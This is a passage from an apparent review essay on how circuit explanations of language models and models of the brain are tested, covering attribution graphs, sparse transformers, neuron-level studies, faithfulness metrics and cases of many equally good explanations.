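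The last result is the strongest because a network that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced the capital of California when the state was changed. But none of the four changes isolates the direct route, so the graph is the only evidence for its contribution.

Some of the other agreement between the graph and the interventions is close to automatic. During an intervention, the researchers overwrite the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer with values calculated in advance, so any direct effect on a feature within that range must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat changes in the target network's answer as the most important evidence. Effects that pass through several features are also informative, because the target network could fail to produce them.

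The researchers also had some freedom in choosing the interventions. Setting a feature to zero often changed too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one that gave the largest effect. The results are therefore better evidence of which features influence which others than of how much each contributes without intervention.

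Another experiment tested, on more examples, the more surprising claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. The model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only on reaching the last word. Altering these features changed the final word only when it was done at the line break. When the researchers injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. A model that chose its rhyme only at the last word would not depend on the line break in this way. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so either the model does not always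 plan ahead or the transcoder misses some of its plans.

### The same output by another route

Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as the extent to which a substitute model relies on the same mechanisms as the model it replaces. They measure it by changing something in both models and comparing the effects. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, a substitute that only matches the output is a simulation, and a mechanistically faithful one is an emulation.

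A substitute model can produce the same values as the target network through different connections. In an invented example, A drives B and B drives C in the target, while A drives both B and C directly in the substitute. If A is 2, then B and C are 2 in both systems, and no ordinary prompt will reveal the difference. But if an experimenter silences B, C falls to 0 in the target and stays at 2 in the substitute.

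Cross-layer features make this kind of shortcut likely. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a substitute model with a separate transcoder for each layer had features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced one another over several layers. The cross-layer version skipped this chain. Its graph was shorter and easier to read, but it describes the wrong mechanism if the target network has the chain.

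Error terms can't fix such a difference, because they are correct only for the original activity. In the earlier example, the transcoder predicted 8, the true output was 10 and the error term was 2. Suppose an intervention lowers the true output to 4 and the transcoder's prediction to 5. The error term is still 2, so the corrected substitute gives 7 instead of 4.

Ameisen and colleagues ran two broader tests on the 18-layer model. In the first, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influences in the graphs was 0.72. In the second, they made the same changes in the substitute and the target. One layer later, the resulting changes in activity had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The disagreement grew from layer to layer.

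Larger transcoders reproduced the target's activations more accurately but did slightly worse on the second test, so the greater accuracy did not come with a closer match in mechanism. Metamers had exposed the same weakness in the networks that predicted responses in the auditory cortex.

### Prompts on which the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Few builders of brain models have reported a comparable failure rate. Lindsey and colleagues describe their published examples as successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The Dallas example therefore shows what the method can do, but not what to expect from it on a new prompt.

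Many of the failures involve attention. Because the substitute copies its attention patterns from the target network, a graph can show that information moved between words but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the option marked B but did not show how the network had identified 1945 as correct. On the indirect-object task, a graph of this kind would probably link "Mary" in the input to "Mary" in the output and omit the S-inhibition heads, which direct attention.

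Error terms cause other failures. In one test, a prompt used scrambled capitals and spelling to disguise a request for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had led the network to refuse.

The labels given to features can also be wrong, even when the graph is accurate. Ameisen and colleagues at first took one arithmetic feature to represent sums ending in 5. They then plotted its activity for every pair of two-digit numbers, an exhaustive check that few topics allow, and found that it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

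Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the interventions on it as Miller and colleagues could with GPT-2 small. Anthropic has since released a software library for finding circuits, along with graphs it had not yet analysed, so others can at least test the method.

### Networks trained to be readable

Explaining a network directly avoids the question of whether a substitute works the same way. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make direct explanation possible by training networks that are easier to understand from the start. The OpenAI team trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels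 of the residual stream (the individual numbers that make it up), which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many channels.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible completions, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which is the loss from always giving the correct completion a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense network that predicted code equally well. The researchers then spent roughly a day on each of three circuits, working out what its parts do.

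| Task | Parts in the explanation | All connections between the main components and the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the closing quotation mark | 12 nodes, 9 edges | 41 |
| Close a simple or a nested list | 7 nodes, 4 edges | 283 |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |

These nodes are much smaller than the attention heads in the indirect-object circuit. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron activates at any opening mark. A second neuron's activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing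 mark.

The circuit for lists detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the network close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete, unpruned network made this mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused an error, as the averaging implied. A network that kept an exact count wouldn't be expected to fail on long lists, so these errors are specific evidence for the proposed mechanism, as the failure to learn a 100-millisecond delay was for the cerebellum simulation. Dense networks of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may average in the same way, but the shared error alone doesn't establish that.

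### Validation by mean ablation

Gao and colleagues checked that the circuits were sufficient by replacing every node outside them with its average over the training data. These averages, taken over all kinds of code, contain much less information about the task than Wang and colleagues' averages over closely matched sentences did. Gao and colleagues also ablated each circuit while leaving the rest of the network running, and performance on the task fell sharply.

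The test was lenient in other ways. The search program rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits to suit the task, and Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. For the list circuit, they removed parts that seemed redundant by hand and rescaled two others to compensate. The short description in the table omits another 59 components, with 1,217 connections.

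Gao and colleagues state that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Values with the same proposed meaning were interchangeable on some tasks but not others. In early experiments, replacing irrelevant nodes' values with values from other text was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation.

They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unnatural activations should harm performance more often than help it. This is plausible, although removing parts can also strengthen a network's tendency to give an answer, as it did in Hanna and Mueller's circuit. Testing the ablated circuit as well as the isolated one reduces the risk of overrating the circuit.

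The main obstacle is that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse network's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on code that should or should not end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

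With a bridge, however, the sparse network is again a substitute for the dense one. The two experiments show that one of the sparse network's channels can influence the dense network in the expected direction, but the dense network may still compute the answer differently.

### The return to single neurons in 2026

The case for a substitute model depends on neurons being too hard to interpret, and several studies challenged that assumption in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that a network's computations can be described with as few MLP neurons as features from a sparse autoencoder, a trained tool similar to a transcoder. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the network's behaviour. On questions like the one about Dallas, small sets of neurons carried out steps such as getting from a city to its state,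 and altering them changed the answer. Researchers can therefore find the two-step explanation without a transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues got a different result in their own comparison, where transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on every measure they used. They had still expected graphs made from raw neurons to be useful.

In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition and could study networks directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported measurements from one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations, leaving one always-active part of each layer untouched, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

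They also tested written descriptions of what neurons do. An AI judge given a description could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a simulation could repair. Unlike a faithfulness score, this result would have been lower if the description had been wrong.

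In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

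They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Each fact is still spread over many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, but these neurons generally represent related concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

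If these results hold up, many explanations will not need a substitute, so the question of whether it shares the target's mechanism will not arise for them. But even if researchers can read each neuron, an explanation may include too many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

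Neurons also belong to the MLP layers, so reading them does not explain why an attention head attends to one word rather than another. Gao and colleagues describe a 2025 extension of Anthropic's method that traces attention patterns back to features. They say it has made some progress but rarely yields simple circuits, because many heads contribute.

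## Whether wrong or rival explanations pass the same tests

Nobody has an explanation of a rat's cortex or of GPT-2 small that is known to be correct, so proposed explanations can't be checked against one. To find out whether a test would catch a wrong explanation, some researchers have tried the test on systems that their designers fully understand. Others have counted how many rival explanations pass a widely accepted test.

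### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The chip has 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. Engineers had already photographed it and traced every connection, so a program could simulate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording started up three games on the simulated chip, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow.

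Engineers can explain this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes or moves numbers held in small stores called registers. Its arithmetic unit contains adders built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A useful method should lead a researcher at least part of the way to this description.

| Method | What it found | Why the finding misleads |
|---|---|---|
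| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | Transistors that only one game needs | They perform simple steps that have nothing to do with a particular game |
| Comparing a transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong preferences for certain brightness levels | The transistors shown as examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
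| Measuring correlations between transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination across many | Brains show the same pattern, although the chip's parts interact in a much simpler way |
| Averaging the activity of a region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | No influence of the accumulator (the store for arithmetic results) on the registers in Pitfall | The accumulator does influence the registers |
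| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | The chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The lesions are the closest equivalent to ablating a transformer's components. Jonas and Kording fixed each transistor in the "on" position and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 were necessary for exactly one game, so a neuroscientist who had only these results might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

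Each of those 186 transistors is necessary for one of the three games and not for the other two. But it would be a mistake to describe a transistor by its game, because its actual job might be one step of an addition that only that game needs during start-up. A fourth game would probably divide the transistors differently. The same caution applies to an attention head that matters for one of the three tasks a researcher has tried. A perfect faithfulness score would not reveal the part's job either. If someone kept every part that Donkey Kong needs and removed the rest, the game would start, but the list of parts would not show that some of them form an adder.

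Jonas and Kording suggest that the damage would have been easier to interpret if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition, while they disabled transistors. They also suggest that a theory would have helped, since a researcher who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. Wang and colleagues had both advantages with GPT-2 small, because they used closely matched sentences and had a simple algorithm to look for.

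The paper divided neuroscientists. Science News reported in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) that some people at an early presentation thought the analogy between brains and chips went much too far. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have many circuits that can compensate for one another, and learning changes the circuits themselves, while a chip runs many programs on the same fixed hardware. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic and didn't necessarily disagree that current methods might never reveal how the brain computes.

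Jonas and Kording accept most of these differences but argue that many of them should make the chip easier to study, because it has one kind of transistor, no random noise and no hidden parts. This answers the point about complexity well, but it is a weaker answer to the point about software. A general-purpose chip uses the same adder for every game, while a brain region may be specialised for one kind of task, so lesions could reveal more about a brain than about a processor.

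A trained neural network is closer to a brain in this respect, since its weights are both its program and its wiring. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes such networks as the right place to test neuroscience's tools, because they can learn complex tasks and researchers can observe and change every part of them.

### Lesions in combination

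Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, responded to the microprocessor study with an experiment of this kind. They used an evolutionary algorithm that changes both the wiring and the weights to produce a small network that plays Space Invaders. The network's average score was 337, compared with 148 for random moves.

They silenced the neurons one at a time, and silencing the neuron labelled 0 had almost no effect. They then cut the connections one at a time, and the most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself. Someone who saw only the first result would conclude that neuron 0 is unimportant, even though it has the most important connection in the network by the second test. The neuron probably uses this connection to inhibit itself, so cutting it makes the neuron send misleading signals, whereas a silenced neuron sends none.

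To resolve the contradiction, the researchers lesioned parts in combination and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. If the parts are added one at a time to an empty network, a part's Shapley value is how much the score rises when that part is added, averaged over all possible orders.

Suppose that A and B do the same job and the network scores 10 if it has at least one of them. Silencing either one alone doesn't change the score, so single lesions make both look useless. When parts are added in order, whichever of the two is added first contributes 10 and the other contributes 0. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 5.

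By this measure, neuron 0 was the most influential in the network. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a few pairs of parts where a second lesion restored some of the performance lost to the first, an effect that single lesions could not have shown.

Combined lesions would also credit GPT-2 small's name movers, whose loss other heads partly make up for. But the number of combinations doubles with every added part, so the researchers sampled 1,000 orderings of the parts. A Shapley value also measures only how much a part contributes. It would probably rank the transistors in the microprocessor's adder highly without showing that they add.

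### Faithfulness scores that favour the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues tested faithfulness itself on ten networks from InterpBench and four published circuits from ordinary language models. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers with built-in mechanisms, so researchers know which components perform the task. The published circuits include the one for indirect objects and one for a task called Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small has to complete text such as "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" with a later year.

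They compared circuits in pairs of equal size, using two measures. The faithfulness score F depends on how closely the circuit's probabilities for all possible outputs match those of the full network. The second measure, Q, is the percentage of held-out prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full network. (For Greater-Than, Q is the percentage of valid answers.) Call the circuit with the higher Q the better one, B, and the other the worse one, W. Misranking occurs when

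Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B),

so that anyone who chose by faithfulness would pick the worse circuit.

One set of comparisons used rival circuits, which the researchers made by swapping some of a known circuit's parts for parts outside it. Another used circuits found by four automatic methods. The last column of the table gives the average difference in Q among the misranked pairs, in percentage points.

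| Circuits compared | Ablation used for the faithfulness score | Pairs misranked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited versions of the Greater-Than circuit | Resampling | 4.4% | 1.2 |
| Edited versions of the Greater-Than circuit | Zero | 53.4% | 25.5 |
| Automatically found circuits, four published tasks | Resampling | 13.2–24.4%, depending on the method | 0.9–2.0 |
| A built-in InterpBench mechanism (task 93) against edited versions | Resampling | 1.1% | 0.1 |
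| A built-in InterpBench mechanism (task 93) against edited versions | Zero | 71.7% | 61.3 |

With zero ablation on the Greater-Than task, choosing between circuits by faithfulness was slightly worse than chance. But avoiding zero ablation does not solve the problem. When the researchers compared the published indirect-object circuit with edited versions, faithfulness scores misranked 33.9 per cent of the pairs with mean ablation and only 3.9 per cent with zero ablation.

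Many of the misrankings behind the figure of 13.2 to 24.4 per cent for automatically found circuits were minor, since the average loss in those pairs was at most two points, or about two answers in a hundred. Such misrankings matter most to someone who uses small differences in faithfulness to decide which method is best.

Some of these close calls may not be mistakes. Suppose the full network gives "Mary" a probability of 51 per cent and "John" 49 per cent. One circuit gives 49 and 51, and another gives 90 and 10. Q favours the second circuit because its answer is right and the first's is wrong. But the first circuit's probabilities are far closer to the network's, and most people would call it the better model of what the network does on that sentence.

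### Context distortion

The much larger errors under zero ablation need another explanation, and Geng and colleagues attribute them at least partly to context distortion. In context distortion, the circuit's components still compute normally, but ablating everything outside the circuit changes some of their inputs.

In an invented example, a head responds only if its inputs add up to more than 6. It normally receives 4 from inside the circuit and 3 from outside, so it responds. If a researcher sets the outside input to zero, the total is 4 and the head does not respond. A circuit with this head then scores badly, even though the network relies on the head. A rival circuit that needs no outside input keeps its high score, whether or not the network normally uses it.

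To test this explanation, the researchers chose 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored the original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair, then checked on new prompts whether the better circuit now had the higher faithfulness. It did in 96 of the 100 pairs.

Some of the 96 successes are more informative than others. In some attempts the researchers restored 80 per cent of the groups of excluded connections, which gives the circuit back most of its normal surroundings. The 60 cases in which restoring about 5 per cent was enough are more impressive. The search also had many chances to succeed, so it would help to know how often the same procedure overturns a correct ranking.

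Geng and colleagues acknowledge that Q, too, measures behaviour under ablation, since it replaces everything outside the circuit by resampling. A circuit could match the network on every held-out prompt and still work differently. The study therefore shows that two ablation-based measures give conflicting results for the published circuits, but it doesn't show which circuit has the right mechanism.

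The InterpBench results don't depend on Q in the same way, because the right mechanism is known in advance. On task 93 under zero ablation, an edited circuit that was certainly wrong scored higher on faithfulness than the built-in mechanism in most comparisons. Resampling almost always ranked the same circuits correctly, so repeating the test with another form of ablation would have exposed the error.

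Changing the formula for faithfulness is less useful. The researchers also scored circuits by the differences in logits and in probabilities between right and wrong answers. Among automatically found circuits for the published tasks, the worse circuit scored better on all three measures in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or about 8 per cent. The three formulas use the same ablated runs, so they can share an error.

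### Many settings for one rhythm

A test can also rank every explanation correctly and still fail to rule out a great many of them. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed this with a small group of nerve cells that produces a rhythm in the stomach of lobsters. Three types of cell fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order, repeating about every second and a half. Neuroscientists know which cells connect to which, so the remaining question was how strong each connection has to be.

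The researchers simulated the circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They had five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, which gave 150 combinations. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to a level that almost completely controls the receiving cell. This gave 135,000 combinations of synapses, and so

150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits.

The researchers simulated all of the circuits, and about 4 million, or 20 per cent, produced bursts in the right order. They then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each cell's burst and the gaps between bursts. On all 15, 452,516 circuits fell within the animals' range.

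Only 2.2 per cent of the circuits passed, so the test was demanding by Roberts and Pashler's standard, which judges a theory by how much it rules out. Yet nearly half a million different settings passed. A modeller who had found one of them by calibration could have reported a match on 15 measures with no reason to suspect that the others existed.

The animals varied fairly widely, so Prinz and colleagues also tried a narrower target. They picked a circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and looked for others that differed from it by less than 10 per cent on every measure. They found a group of 633, across which most of the synapse strengths still covered the full range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports a similar result for a simpler type of model. Even among circuits with closely matched timing, seven of the 15 parameters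 spanned more than 94 per cent of the range the modellers allowed.

The rhythm did restrict one synapse, the connection from the LP cell to the PY cell. It was almost always weak in the circuits that passed, and it is weak in real animals too. The match to the recordings is therefore good evidence about this synapse and much poorer evidence about most of the others. When they report their results, builders of larger brain models could also list which parameters a successful test narrows down.

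*Models Wagging the Dog*, a critical reply by Nowotny and Rabinovich, questions whether a database of models is a suitable way to find out how real nervous systems are built. The simulations show that an animal could produce the rhythm with very different settings, but evidence that animals do so has to come from animals. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that experiments have found two- to sixfold differences in many of the parameters that matter. These differences are large for circuits that work equally well, but far smaller than the hundredfold range in the models.

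Marder also describes a test that distinguishes circuits that produce the same rhythm. Her laboratory studied the rhythm in crabs while changing temperature, acidity and potassium. All the animals coped well with large changes, but when the changes were extreme enough for the rhythm to collapse, the underlying differences between animals became visible. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) describes a gentler test, in which injecting current into a rhythmic network shifts the timing of its cells and reveals how strongly they are connected.

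More recordings of the normal rhythm would not have distinguished between these circuits, just as observing more well-timed blinks would not settle the dispute about cerebellar timing.

### Thousands of perfect explanations for a tiny network

A lobster's nerve cells are hard to measure, so one might expect the problem to disappear when researchers can see every number in a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that it does not. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR out of simpler steps, including

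(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

Both formulas are right for every input, so only the steps in between can show which of them a network uses.

The researchers tested every possible circuit in the network by deleting everything outside that circuit, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then searched for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

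For example, a hypothetical neuron has an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. These activations all fit two different descriptions. The neuron computes OR if a researcher treats any activation above 0.3 as a 1, but it computes AND if the cut-off is 0.7.

Méloux and colleagues then used interventions to test proposed algorithms. For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that might carry out its steps. To check a candidate, they replaced a neuron's activation with one from a different input and compared the effect on the output with the effect of making the same change in the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed every check, including at least one for each algorithm.

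So exact interventions on a fully visible network did not identify a single mechanism. An intervention can distinguish two explanations only if they predict different results. XOR has only four input combinations, so there are few different activations to swap and few chances for the predictions to differ.

Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one circuit interpretation.

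These totals overcount the different explanations. The researchers didn't require a circuit to be free of useless parts, so some of the 85 may differ only by a neuron that does nothing. But the two algorithms in the intervention test are different accounts of how the network reaches its answer, and removing useless parts would not make them the same.

Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same size on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. They had expected this, because a network that computes more functions has less spare capacity to fit an alternative. They also recommend a stricter intervention test, in which an explanation has to account for all of the network's internal states, not only the ones it includes.

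It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, which are vastly larger but also perform vastly more tasks. To move towards more realistic data, the researchers trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away in large models should explain why. That seems fair, since GPT-2 small has backup heads and so has spare capacity.

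### Random circuits, near misses and accidental overlap

All of these rivals would have passed a comparison with a null baseline, because they do far better than chance. Null baselines detect a cruder error, a test so easy that almost anything passes.

*MechRL* includes such a check. Its program found circuits for seven behaviours that it had not seen in training, and random subgraphs with the same number of edges scored 0.00 on all seven. This rules out the possibility that any few hundred edges would do. But random subgraphs are easy to beat, because information has to travel along an unbroken chain of edges to reach the output. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges in this analysis, and one of the circuits has 628. A random selection of 628 edges has about an eight in a million chance of including all three edges of a particular three-step route.

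The paper also reports that its circuits contain nearly all the components that earlier researchers had named, such as seven out of seven for choosing the right pronoun. This result needs its own baseline, because a circuit with hundreds of edges may include most of the network's 158 nodes (counting the input and output) whether or not they matter.

A better baseline is an explanation that is only partly wrong. Geng and colleagues replaced a known share of each published circuit with edges from outside it, so their edited circuits can serve as this baseline. The table gives the average Q for circuits of the same size as the original.

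| Share of edges replaced | Indirect objects | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 87.0% | 93.4% |
| 20% | 66.2% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 53.0% | 55.7% |
| 75% | 47.7% | 53.7% |

On the Greater-Than task, a circuit with a tenth of its edges replaced still gave valid answers 93 per cent of the time. A score of 93 per cent is therefore good evidence that most of a circuit is right, but not that any particular edge belongs in it. Comparison with a random circuit of the same size would not show that the test tolerates some wrong edges, because the random circuit would fail badly.

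Claims about features need baselines as well. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that readable features also appear in transformers with random weights, so a feature's readability is not enough to show that training produced it. The audio networks with scrambled weights provided the same kind of baseline for predictions of brain activity.

Baselines matter just as much when researchers compare two circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared the circuits of an ordinary network with those of a network in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. The two networks seemed to have much in common when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads, but the overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to a random baseline.

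The agreement between the heads depended heavily on how the software dealt with ties. Suppose that 100 heads in each network have the same score. If the software always takes the first ten on the list, the two networks will appear to share all ten. If the software picks ten of the tied heads at random in each network, they will share one on average. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

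They also tested one claim about their circuits without relying on overlap. Some components appeared in the circuit for proofs that combine several rules, but not in the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these components in a sparse network made it worse at the combined proofs but left its accuracy on the individual rules largely intact. This selective effect would be unexpected if the extra components were accidents of the extraction method.

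### When several circuits may all be right

A defender of circuit explanations can reply that more than one circuit for the same behaviour can be correct. A network with two working copies of a mechanism contains two circuits, and each accurately describes part of the network. According to Sheng and Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a single task in a language model can have several faithful circuits with different structures, which they found by penalising overlap during the search.

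This view is reasonable and testable. If circuits A and B are both at work in the full network, or either can take over from the other, the behaviour should survive ablating either one alone but not both together. If the behaviour disappears when only A is ablated, B was not a working alternative. B may have scored well only because ablating the rest of the network let it produce the behaviour. Faithfulness alone can't distinguish these cases, but Wang and colleagues' completeness test can, and so can the combined lesions that Fakhar and Hilgetag used.

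Redundancy is a less convincing defence when the rival explanations concern the same components, as when a single neuron can be described as either OR or AND. Méloux and colleagues discuss a more practical reply, that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour and allow people to control it. If two explanations do this equally well, it may not matter which one a researcher uses. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms and make identical predictions.

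The comparison with physics holds only if the rival explanations make identical predictions. Physicists can prove that the two formulations agree in general, whereas researchers who propose a circuit explanation usually know only that it agrees with its rivals on the inputs and interventions they have tried. The circuits in Marder's crabs all kept up a good rhythm through large changes in temperature, but the differences between them mattered once conditions became extreme.

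## The brain tests and the circuit tests compared

Rival explanations can predict the same results for every test researchers have tried so far, so it matters which tests researchers have run on the four brain models and the two kinds of circuit explanation. In the table, an intervention counts only if researchers carried it out on an animal, a piece of tissue or a target network, not just in a simulation.

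| Case | Evidence used for fitting | Held-out data | Conditions new in kind | Predicted interventions | Rival or null baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical column | Firing rates, two whisker experiments | Three later experiments | Silencing with light, moving stripes | Lower calcium in slices | Shuffled spikes, for one result |
| Cerebellum | Known features of blink learning | Lesion and drug experiments | Pole balancing, with no animal data | Lesions, drugs in the olive | Versions with and without feedback, but none with another timer |
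| Auditory nerve | Most of the nerve recordings | Gerbil recordings | Tones with added noise | None | Eight models, compared only with one another |
| Networks for auditory cortex | Responses to half the sounds | Responses to the other half | Metamers and other artificial sounds | None | Filter model, random or shuffled weights |
| Indirect-object circuit | Sentences from 15 templates | New names and objects, in a later benchmark | Sentences that repeat both names | Swapped names and positions | Random and edited circuits, in later studies |
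| Attribution graphs | The target's activations, with a correction for each prompt | Test prompts, for the substitute model alone | Not in the main tests | Swapped features, such as California for Texas | Graphs built from neurons |

Only the two hearing cases lack a predicted intervention, because the researchers changed the sounds and not the ear or the brain. They are therefore the most exposed to underdetermination, although artificial sounds have already revealed some faults in the models. Among the brain models, the cerebellum simulation has the best record of interventions, since experimenters tested several of its predictions in living animals.

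Baselines are the weakest part of the evidence for most of the brain models. The networks for auditory cortex are the exception. Later studies by other researchers added baselines for the indirect-object circuit.

### Faithfulness as a behavioural match

Researchers test a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and comparing outputs, so faithfulness is a behavioural match under an intervention. To get the same evidence about the cerebellum, an experimenter would have to disable everything in a rabbit's brain except the proposed timing loop and its links to the eyelid, then see whether the rabbit still blinked on time. The actual lesion and drug experiments instead disturbed one part and left the rest running, which is closer to Wang and colleagues' completeness test.

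The column's response statistics, firing rates and delays, describe activity inside the column, whereas a faithfulness score measures only the output, so the two are not exact counterparts. Comparing the activity of a circuit's heads in the intact network would not test the circuit, because the heads belong to that network and their activity matches automatically. A closer equivalent would be to ablate the rest of the network and check whether each head in the circuit still attends to the same words and outputs nearly the same numbers.

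*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes matching what a system computes from matching the steps it takes. Matching the steps requires matching what is computed, but there is no agreed way to measure whether the steps match. The closest measure is completeness, which would take far too long to compute in full. On this view, faithfulness scores can rule out a circuit but cannot confirm one. Even ruling out a circuit because of a low score requires some care, since context distortion can make a correct circuit look wrong.

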